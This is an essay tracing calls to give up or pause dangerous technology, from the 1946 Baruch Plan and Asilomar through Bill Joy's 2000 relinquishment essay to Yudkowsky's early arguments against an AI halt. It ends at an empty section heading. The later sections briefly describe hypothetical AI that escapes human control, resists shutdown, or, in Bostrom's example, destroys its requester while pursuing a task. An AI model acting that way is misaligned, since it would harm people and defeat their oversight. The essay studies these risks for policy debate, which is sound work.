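# Calls to Forgo or Halt Dangerous AI, from Relinquishment in 2000 to the Pause Movement

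## What relinquishment, moratorium and pause mean, and the precedents

Since 2000, scientists, writers and campaigners have proposed that humanity give up, ban or pause the development of artificial intelligence (AI) that could escape human control. They argue that people should not build a technology that might kill everyone. For about twenty years, most researchers who worried about AI rejected this proposal. They expected that no agreement would bind every company and government able to do the work, and that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would build it first. An open letter revived the idea in March 2023, and in 2026 the heads of several AI companies themselves called for slower development.

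Both camps argue partly from history, often citing the 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the renunciation of biological weapons from 1969, and the 1974 halt that geneticists called on some of their own experiments.

### The terms

Proposals to stop a technology differ in what stops, for how long, who decides, and what ends the halt.

| Term | What stops | For how long | Who decides | What ends it |
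|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | Development of a technology, sometimes also the research it needs | Indefinitely | Anyone, from one scientist to all states | A change of mind |
| Ban | Whatever a law or treaty forbids | Indefinitely | Governments | Repeal |
| Moratorium | A named activity | A fixed time, or until stated conditions hold | The people doing the work, or an authority over them | The date or the conditions |
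| Pause | Training of AI systems above some level of capability or computing power | Temporarily | Developers by agreement, or governments | A date, or conditions such as adequate safeguards |
| Slowdown | Nothing, but progress becomes slower | As long as the measures last | Companies or governments | Lifting the measures |

A pause is a moratorium on one activity, the training of powerful AI models. The condition for ending a moratorium often matters more than its name. For example, a moratorium that lasts until developers can prove their systems safe is a ban in practice if nobody can produce the proof.

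Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including scientific research and strategic planning. People who fear it think humans could not reliably outwit it or switch it off if it worked against them.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. Developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Good scores in training do not guarantee that the model will have good aims in other situations.

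Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. People who draft rules like it because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because large amounts of it require chips and electricity that outsiders may be able to count. It is an imperfect stand-in for danger, since better methods let later developers reach the same capability with less compute.

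### The prisoner's dilemma

The most common argument against stopping is that rivals will carry on. People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory, which is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two states, A and B, can each build a dangerous technology or hold back. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, in invented units.

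| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by building. A does better by building in either case, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promises alone do not help, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

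A treaty can change the payoffs. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p* and the other parties then impose a penalty of *F*, the expected penalty for cheating is *pF*. Building beats holding back by 1 in both columns, so holding back is the better choice once *pF* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 4, the inspectors need a better than one-in-four chance of catching the cheat. If they have no chance, no penalty is large enough, which is why arguments about treaties so often become arguments about verification, or how the parties check on each other.

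The table also assumes that the builder survives. Suppose the technology, whoever builds it, has a probability *q* of destroying everyone, an outcome worth 0 to both sides. Building alone is then worth 4(1 − *q*), which drops below 3 once *q* passes one quarter. Above that point, neither side wants to build if it trusts the other to hold back, though each would still build if it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and reassuring each side that the other will hold back can be enough to keep both from building. Two people who disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone may therefore disagree, without noticing, about whether the world faces a stag hunt or the game in the table.

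### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government offered to give them up. The offer grew out of a March report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer leading its expert consultants. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the drafters assumed inspection alone would not work. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant with a military use. States would keep civilian power stations under licence. The authority would spread its plants across countries so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

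President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, and Baruch reworked it. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech he gave at the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch argued that if only the authority may run dangerous plants, anyone else running one is proof of a violation, and inspectors need not guess at intentions. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to block it. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the system of controls worked.

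Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban the bomb, destroy all stocks within three months, and only then consider how to check on each other. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

Each sequence left one side exposed. Baruch's began with a survey of Soviet resources, during which the United States would keep its bombs and could still back out. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had two cards to play, the secrecy of its uranium reserves and of its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's sequence would have disarmed the United States before it had any way to know what the Soviet Union was building. Inspection could not easily solve the problem either. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to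 imagine a scheme open enough to satisfy Washington without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

Ten countries voted for the plan at the end of December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto, and no country gave up anything. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

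How much this failure proves depends on whether either government wanted an agreement. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies free of outside control. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. By the middle of 1946 the US administration had also lost any hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and many American officials were sure their atomic monopoly would last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined. That seems right, and it makes the failure a poor test of what two governments could do if both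 wanted control.

The comparison with AI is loose. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, and controlling the nuclear supply chain disrupts few other industries, whereas private companies develop AI and sell it across the economy. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after a first strike, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI. But they judge that the great powers knew less about each other in 1946 than they do today, and had more sharply opposed interests. *Cold War to Code War*, from the campaign group ControlAI, concludes from the plan's failure that states resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would gain, so an AI treaty should make giving it up politically easier.

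Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a weaker version of the authority Baruch had proposed. The agency oversees nuclear material but does not own the world's supply. By 1957 prospectors had found too much uranium for anyone to control every mine.

### Biological weapons, from 1969

The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, renounced all biological weapons, lethal and incapacitating, because of their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Research would continue only for defence, but the line between defensive and offensive research was blurry from the beginning, because the formal order, the State Department's *National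 Security Decision Memorandum 35*, still allowed any study of offensive agents that the defensive work required. The government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities.

Washington had concluded that the country was safer without the weapons whatever others did, so it did not see the decision as a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping its nuclear arsenal also made the weapons easier to give up. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) held the decision up as a model for other technologies, arguing that such weapons are hard to invent and easy to copy.

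The Biological Weapons Convention extended the renunciation to every state that joined. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, came into force in March 1975, and forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. It does not provide for inspectors. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification and a ban on research from an earlier British draft, but the historians Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan say the draft never included on-site verification.

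At the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme. It grew to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Seven or eight standby plants could together have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a covert military facility in Sverdlovsk. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* puts the death toll at 68. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and a joint team of Russian and American researchers could trace the source only after the Soviet Union fell.

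The director of one of the programme's main laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989 and exposed it to British and American officials. Between May 1990 and July 1991, they pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to close it. Gorbachev knew of the programme but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to end it, but talks on access to the military laboratories broke down in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

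The Soviet side could not check on the Americans either. After Nixon's announcement, US agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow a false story that the American programme was secretly continuing, and they kept up the deception until 1971. Leitenberg doubts that it influenced the Soviet decision, but there were no inspectors to dispel the suspicion it created.

American restraint appears to have held, and Soviet intelligence never found an offensive programme in the United States between 1971 and 1992. Opponents of an AI halt can point to the Soviet violation as a warning. It is good evidence that a ban nobody can check will not hold back a state that wants to cheat, but it provides little evidence about bans with inspectors, since the parties never agreed on any. The parties are still discussing verification. CBW Events, a chronicle of chemical and biological arms diplomacy, lists compliance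 and verification among the topics before a working group on strengthening the convention, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled that group's ninth session for August 2026.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique they called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a modified gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One was putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into bacteria that did not naturally carry them. The other was inserting DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Other research could continue, though they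 urged caution in joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

The request had no legal force, and no one inspected laboratories. Compliance depended on the small size of the field, where researchers knew roughly what their competitors were doing. A scientist who violated the moratorium could also hardly publish the results without revealing the violation. Berg later recalled that the moratorium held everywhere. It was also easy to keep, because it covered a narrow set of experiments and the scientists who gave them up expected to resume before long.

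They did so within a year. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with graded precautions, under which riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weaker host bacteria. They advised against a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents failed to occur. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, broke the guidelines by using a carrier molecule before the Institutes had certified it. The team later destroyed the clones.

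Asilomar is the most favourable of these precedents for a pause, since the scientists doing the work stopped voluntarily and resumed under better rules. But the appeal worked on scientists who published their results and depended on their colleagues' good opinion. During the same months, the Soviet biological weapons programme was growing in secret. Leitenberg writes that its purpose was to apply the new molecular genetics to pathogens, and its scientists wanted, among other things, bacteria that antibiotics could not kill.

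## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the replies, 2000–2005

The argument over relinquishment began with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. Drexler (1986), in *Engines of Creation*, imagined "assemblers", machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that such machines, in the form of artificial bacteria tougher than real ones, might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. Nanotechnologists nicknamed this kind of accident "grey goo".

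Drexler still opposed any attempt to suppress the technology. He argued that those who obeyed a ban would fall behind those who ignored it, and that less careful developers would build the dangerous machines anyway. He wanted careful developers to develop the technology first and build defences, including an "active shield" of machines that would find and destroy runaway replicators, much as an immune system destroys germs. His plan works only if the defences are ready before an accident or attack.

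### Joy's essay

Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, read Drexler's book in the 1980s and enjoyed it, but physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon. Two conversations changed his mind. In the autumn of 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would soon merge with intelligent machines, and the following summer a physicist told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy's essay came out in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology. Markoff (2000) reported it in the New York Times as a break with a self-congratulatory industry.

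Joy began with self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a microbe, nanomachine or robot that copies itself can multiply one mistake millions of times. He called the fields likely to produce such things GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and counted intelligent machines as part of robotics. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, and thought it would be a small step from one intelligent robot to a species of them.

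He then compared GNR with nuclear weapons. A country needed rare materials and closely guarded information to build a bomb, but Joy thought GNR weapons would need only knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups or even individuals. Governments had developed the bomb in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing GNR for profit, through a series of advances that each looked sensible.

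Joy considered two ways to escape the danger and rejected both. Moving into space would abandon most people on Earth, and the danger might follow the settlers. Defensive shields would take too long to build and would be at least as dangerous as the threat, since nothing could stop Drexler's planetary immune system from attacking the life it was meant to protect. That left relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

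The step about shields is the weakest in Joy's argument. He supported it with the failure of Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan and a brief comparison with autoimmune disease, then extended it to genetics and robotics with hardly any argument. But vaccines and antiviral drugs are shields against engineered disease, and they do not threaten the biosphere. By 2005 Joy was calling for a crash programme to develop such defences.

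His evidence for the size of the danger was also thin. He cited educated guesses by the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance" of surviving. In April 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas presented *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* as a first effort to quantify the risk of grey goo.

### How Joy hoped to enforce it

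Joy spent several paragraphs on how to enforce relinquishment. He wanted a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to reveal much of what they were doing, so he proposed new legal protection for their intellectual property. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if they suffered for it. He expected people to resist the loss of privacy. Critics passed over these paragraphs. Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, complained that Joy offered little practical advice beyond relinquishment, and others treated the idea as an appeal to everyone's good nature.

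Biological weapons were a poor model, since the convention that bans them has no inspectors and the Soviet Union had violated it for years. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Joy also cited, does have inspectors, but they can work from lists of known chemicals. Joy himself said that a ban is harder to verify when forbidden work is harder to tell from legitimate work. GNR is close to the worst case by that standard. A laboratory developing gene therapies, for example, may use much the same equipment and skills as one designing a pathogen.

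Joy also conceded a point that his opponents could use, which was that ideas, unlike uranium or plutonium, do not need mining or refining and "can be freely copied". Joy saw this as a reason to hurry, because nobody can take knowledge back once it has spread. But inspectors can control uranium because it is scarce and measurable, and Joy had not identified anything scarce in genetics, nanotechnology or robotics for them to measure.

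### Kurzweil and fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and often defended him against people who called the dangers science fiction. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) rejected Joy's remedy of relinquishment. He saw nanotechnology as the result of a trend towards smaller parts across all of engineering, to which countless separate projects contributed. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the field advanced by hundreds of small steps, "each benign in itself". He argued that to prevent the end result, a government would have to forbid these steps and so give up nearly all technology, which he thought only a totalitarian state could do.

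This is a good argument against banning a whole field, but it does not rule out banning a particular product the field might lead to. Kurzweil favoured some bans of this kind, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not build machines that could replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. Under the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would instead have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so its owners could stop it from multiplying by cutting off the signal.

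Kurzweil agreed with Joy that people should forgo some technologies, and said their dispute was about "granularity". But his safeguards would bind only those who accepted them, and he admitted that the broadcast architecture was impossible in ordinary biology, where every cell carries its own DNA. His examples were all physical replicators. He proposed no comparable safeguards for machines more intelligent than people, although he agreed with Joy that they were coming and might not stay friendly.

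He also argued that a broad ban would drive research underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. That depends on what the research requires. If knowledge alone is enough, as Joy feared, a few people in hiding could finish the work. But a terrorist group cut off from suppliers and colleagues would not get far if the work takes decades of progress across many industries, as Kurzweil believed of nanotechnology. A large state might still make progress in secret, as the Soviet biological weapons programme had shown.

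Kurzweil found the record with computer viruses, which also replicate themselves, reassuring. Programmers had kept the damage from viruses below a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people get from computers, and he expected a far stronger response to anything that could kill. However, programmers learned to stop viruses through thousands of attacks, and people can usually restore an infected computer from a backup. Nobody could learn this way from a replicator whose first escape was fatal. In his 2003 testimony Kurzweil pointed out another weakness in the comparison. Regulators slow down the people who develop medical defences, but they do not slow down bioterrorists, who work without approval.

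### More's case for going faster

Max More, a philosopher who led a group of technological optimists, was less friendly. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". (Eliezer Yudkowsky, soon to become the best-known early writer on AI risk, replied to Joy as well.)

More thought it obvious that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits. He pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. That example is weaker than he made it sound, because controls had slowed the spread a great deal. Fewer than ten countries had nuclear weapons in 2000, more than half a century after the first test. But those controls relied on scarce materials, and Joy had conceded that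 GNR might not need any.

More's main worry was that relinquishment would only partly succeed. If only responsible people held back, they would disarm themselves and leave the most powerful technologies to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to speed up instead. His argument depends on how likely careless developers are to build the technology and how much safer careful ones would be. Suppose, for illustration, that careful developers have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if they go ahead, and that if they succeed they can protect everyone from then on. Careless developers have a 20% chance of causing one. If the careful developers hold back, the risk is 20% multiplied by the chance that the careless ones build the technology. Holding back is safer only if that chance is below one in four, and More thought it close to certain. But if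 nobody knows how to control the technology, careful developers are as likely to cause a catastrophe as careless ones, and holding back is safer if there is any chance that the others will fail to build it.

More also wrote as though stopping for a while would forfeit the lead, but a country that is far ahead has more room to pause. In Times Higher Education's *Nanotechnology*, the arms control researcher Jürgen Altmann urged the United States to slow its military nanotechnology. He argued that the country was so far ahead that it would lose nothing by slowing, and that this could allow time to negotiate limits.

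More's ethical objection does not depend on any forecast. People die every day of diseases that new technology might cure, and he regarded accepting those deaths for the sake of caution as complicity. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite. The comparison is unfair to Joy, who had quoted extinction risks of around a third, far too high to dismiss as remote. More also said that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and progress above mere survival, a ranking that many people who want the same cures would reject.

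### Brown and Duguid on society's brakes

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, accused Joy of tunnel vision. They argued that he had looked at where the technology was heading and ignored the people who would have a say in it. They compared his predictions with those made about nuclear power. Enthusiasts in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties slowed the industry "to a crawl". In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), Brown and Duguid recalled that experts in 1974 were still predicting 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100.

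Genetically modified crops had run into similar trouble within a few years. Monsanto suspended research on sterile seeds after protests. Another company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize contaminated other crops.

These cases weaken Kurzweil's argument as much as Joy's. Democracies had slowed two large, profitable technologies without becoming totalitarian. But in both cases the public could see the product and refuse to buy it or live near it, and in the nuclear case two reactor accidents had alarmed them. Public pressure did not stop governments from building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. It is therefore more likely to slow commercial products than secret or military work, and it may come too late if the first accident is so destructive that no one can respond.

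Brown and Duguid also thought Joy was skipping steps, and joked that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". They argued that replicators need a suitable environment, and that early ones would be so fragile that people could contain them by controlling that environment. This was a fair point about grey goo, but they were much too confident about AI. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language, common sense or learning ability of a five-year-old, and that artificial life would be no threat until it could do things like enter a debate or take a class. AI systems now debate fluently and pass university examinations.

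However, they wanted new institutions as inventive as those of the early twentieth century, and they thought warnings like Joy's could stir people to prevent the predicted disasters. If so, relinquishment might be one of the actions people choose.

### What the proposal lacked

Joy never specified exactly what to ban. His phrase "certain kinds of knowledge" could mean the recipe for one pathogen or most of modern biology, and his critics mostly attacked the broad reading. By contrast, when Paul Berg and his colleagues called for a moratorium in 1974, they listed two kinds of experiment that any biologist could recognise.

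Joy also wrote that the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching", but he did not say what event or measurement should start a halt, or what finding would end it. Since he expected the decisive breakthrough to come without warning, people could not wait for a sign of it before acting.

Finally, no group of people had a reason to fight for the proposal. Joy appealed mainly to scientists and engineers, whose work he wanted to restrict. He suggested taking the subject to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, and by October 2000 he was speaking in public about once a week, Dixon reported. He did not build an organisation to press for relinquishment.

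### The call for a nanotechnology moratorium

The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, came closer to supplying what Joy had left out. In 2002 it demanded an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, according to the Foresight Institute's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials*. These materials are ordinary substances, such as carbon, in particles so small that they behave in new ways. ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) announced an 80-page report that January and warned that the industry was growing in an almost total regulatory vacuum. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that the group now also wanted to halt all research on molecular manufacturing, the kind of nanotechnology Drexler had imagined.

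ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) justified the moratorium on nanomaterials by explaining that regulators did not test nanoparticles if they had already approved the same substance in larger pieces. Companies were selling the particles in sunscreens, including some for babies, and two recent studies had found that carbon nanotubes could damage the lungs of mice. The group's director, Pat Mooney, said the moratorium could be short if scientists agreed on safety protocols and governments agreed on oversight. His higher priority was a permanent international body to assess new technologies. Taipei Times (2003) described a worldwide network of social, labour and environmental groups that ETC Group was trying to alarm.

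Critics attacked both requests. The law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds told Semiconductor Digest that a ban on molecular manufacturing was like "a moratorium on faster-than-light travel", since nobody was doing it. The comparison made the ban look silly, but it also meant that the ban would have disrupted almost no work. Reynolds also said that regulators should judge nanomaterials by what they do, regardless of how people make them. This was a stronger objection, because "nanomaterial" covers both harmless and harmful substances. Researchers at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology repeated Kurzweil's warning, telling Nanotechnology Now that a global shutdown of molecular nanotechnology would drive research underground and could create a black market.

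No national government adopted the moratorium. In April 2003 the House committee that heard Kurzweil was considering a bill to authorise up to $350 million for nanoscale research, according to a summary of the *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). The committee's chairman wanted more effort to assess the risks, while Kurzweil testified that existing regulations were sufficient for nanoparticles. The moratorium campaign may have had some effect on governments' views of regulation. ETC Group's *Nanotech* (2004) reported that governments in Europe and North America were reluctantly admitting that their safety rules might be inadequate, though the group had an interest in saying so. By then the dispute was very different from Joy's. The moratorium's supporters were worried about toxic dust, and Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes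 on humanity's little helpers* noted that the ETC Group had set grey goo aside.

### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil agreed that the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, should have been kept secret. American scientists had reconstructed the virus, and the US government had published its full genome in GenBank, a public database. In a New York Times article, which Boing Boing (2005) reproduced in part, the two men called the publication "extremely foolish".

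Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, compared the genome with the design of an atomic bomb. A bomb builder also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but someone with the genome could try to synthesise the virus or, more easily, add its eight genes to an ordinary flu virus. A bomb in a city might kill a million people, whereas the virus could kill tens of millions. Supporters of publication replied that the data would help scientists detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy thought scientists could get most of that benefit if the government published particular findings, such as a mutation that might explain the virus's virulence, and shared the full sequence only with researchers who gave security assurances. They also called for international agreements on such publications and a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses.

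This was fine-grained relinquishment with a specific target, and it restricted publication but not the research. The position was awkward for Kurzweil, who argued in the Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* that people had controlled computer viruses because the necessary knowledge was widely available, and that restricting it would have made the world less safe. The two positions are compatible if defenders can use knowledge faster than attackers can. That is plausible for software, which a programmer can patch in hours, but much less so for a new strain of influenza, for which a vaccine takes months.

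Kurzweil and Joy were also too late to stop the release of the 1918 flu genome, which the journal *Science* had made a condition of publishing the research. They admitted that withdrawing it would be like trying to get horses back into a barn. Kurzweil still urged its immediate removal from the web, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'*, but the sequence remained public.

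## Why early AI risk researchers judged a halt impossible, 2001–2014

Some of the firmest opponents of relinquishment feared AI as much as Joy did. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom both thought that a badly designed superintelligence could wipe out humanity without any malice. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagined a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He thought it misguided to assign less than a 25% chance to an existential disaster from any cause, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Yet both men wanted someone to build superintelligence soon.

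### No "we" to relinquish anything

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out a design for what he called Friendly AI, a system that would go on benefiting people however intelligent it became. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that had started a Friendly AI project. Near the end, he marked regulation and relinquishment with minus signs. He gave a plus sign to "selective support", which meant speeding up the technology you prefer.

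Yudkowsky began his objection to relinquishment with Joy's repeated statement that "we" must give up these technologies. The word, he replied, assumed "a degree of social unity that humanity simply does not possess". He argued that if people could decide together not to develop AI, they could more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. At most, he thought, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI, and the rest would keep developing it.

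Yudkowsky's comparison with hunger is weaker evidence than he thought. Governments that had not come close to ending hunger agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and largely did. He had a better reason for treating AI as a special case, which was that AI and nanotechnology are "catalytic". A ban on a catalytic technology fails if anyone develops it even once, while a ban on cloning or genetically modified crops succeeds if it keeps the product rare. Bostrom pointed out that imperfect enforcement may be enough to protect the ozone layer, but a single violator might defeat a ban on superintelligence.

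Yudkowsky also expected the number of people able to cheat on a ban to grow. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and he thought that the more computing power researchers had, the less brilliant they would need to be. The intelligence required to build AI would slowly fall until the best existing project could succeed. Under a ban it would keep falling, bringing AI within reach of noncompliant states, then noncompliant factions, then "a lone hacker in a basement", and eventually someone might create it by accident. He wanted anyone who claimed to be able to halt Moore's Law to rid the world of nuclear weapons first, as a test case, since those have few or no civilian uses.

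The argument from Moore's Law is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a ten-year moratorium. For example, if the chips for an AI project cost $1 billion and their price halved every two years, they would still cost about $31 million after ten years, which is more than a lone hacker could afford. After 40 years they would cost about $1,000.

But Yudkowsky saw no benefit in such a delay. Faster computers make AI easier to build, but he thought they do nothing to make it Friendly, because that depends on design and understanding. Each year of better chips would widen the gap between the skill needed to build an AI and the skill needed to build a safe one. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive shortly after computers first became powerful enough.

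But people can stop building AI without stopping research on how to make it safe, and that research benefits from more time even if faster chips don't help it. Yudkowsky could overlook this because he expected the safety work to be a small job. He predicted that even a hurried project would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly. By 2008 he was describing Friendly AI as an extremely difficult technical challenge, and extra years of research are more valuable when the problem is harder.

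### The damage from a failed ban

Yudkowsky thought a failed ban would be worse than no ban. Like Kurzweil and More, he expected it to drive the work out of sight and give less careful developers the lead. He also expected it to stop academics from spreading the theory of Friendly AI. Even a campaign that never changed the law could do harm, he thought, by teaching the public to see AIs as enemies to be restrained, whereas he wanted to build an AI that did not want to hurt anyone. It would also discredit safety researchers along with the rest of the field. He conceded that campaigners could limit this damage by attacking AI researchers instead of AIs and by being slightly gentler with the careful projects, but he thought hoping for such well-informed campaigners verged on fantasy.

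He used made-up numbers to illustrate the kind of mistake he feared. One option carries a 20% risk of an existential disaster. The other gives a 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. The total risk of the second option is 85.5%, but he thought frightened people might prefer it because it offers some hope of complete escape.

Under these numbers, a failed attempt is very harmful. If failure leaves a 90% risk, an attempt needs a better than 78% chance of success to beat the 20% option. If failure only raises the risk from 20% to 25%, an attempt is worthwhile once its chance of success passes one in five. Anyone weighing a ban therefore needs to know how much harm a failed one does, as well as how likely it is to fail. Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect great harm but no example of a ban that had caused it.

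### Strategies that need everyone

The best-known version of the argument is in Yudkowsky's chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the countries in the United Nations. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because one person or a small group can defeat it with catastrophic results. Yudkowsky wrote that unanimous strategies "are unworkable, but it does not stop people from proposing them".

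Under this scheme, speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting one tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy. Yudkowsky thought a slowdown was possible, because majoritarian strategies sometimes succeeded when people had decades to pursue them. But he considered it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through a global political change.

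A halt to AI would have to be unanimous if a single AI could cause a global catastrophe and a small group could build one. Yudkowsky defended the first premise at length. He argued that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level. He also compared self-improvement to a chain reaction. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 1.0006 more, its intelligence grows rapidly, but at 0.9994 the process dies out. He wrote that whether one AI could do global damage was a fact of nature, like the speed of light, and not something people could decide.

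He treated the second premise as almost equally fixed. His "Moore's Law of Mad Science" said that every 18 months "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point". The joke had a serious purpose, since he counted any increase in available computing power as a net harm. However, people decide what chips cost, who makes them and who may buy them, and those decisions partly determine how many groups can build a powerful AI.

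Yudkowsky's own plan was local. Someone should build a Friendly AI before anyone built a hostile one, and the Friendly AI could then prevent hostile ones from being built. In effect, he expected a superintelligence to enforce a ban on dangerous AI. Without such an enforcer, researchers would keep building AIs and sooner or later build a hostile one. The plan replaced an intractable political problem with a technical one that someone had to solve at the first attempt, ahead of every less careful rival. He did not estimate whether this was more likely to work than a treaty.

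### How the number of possible defectors matters

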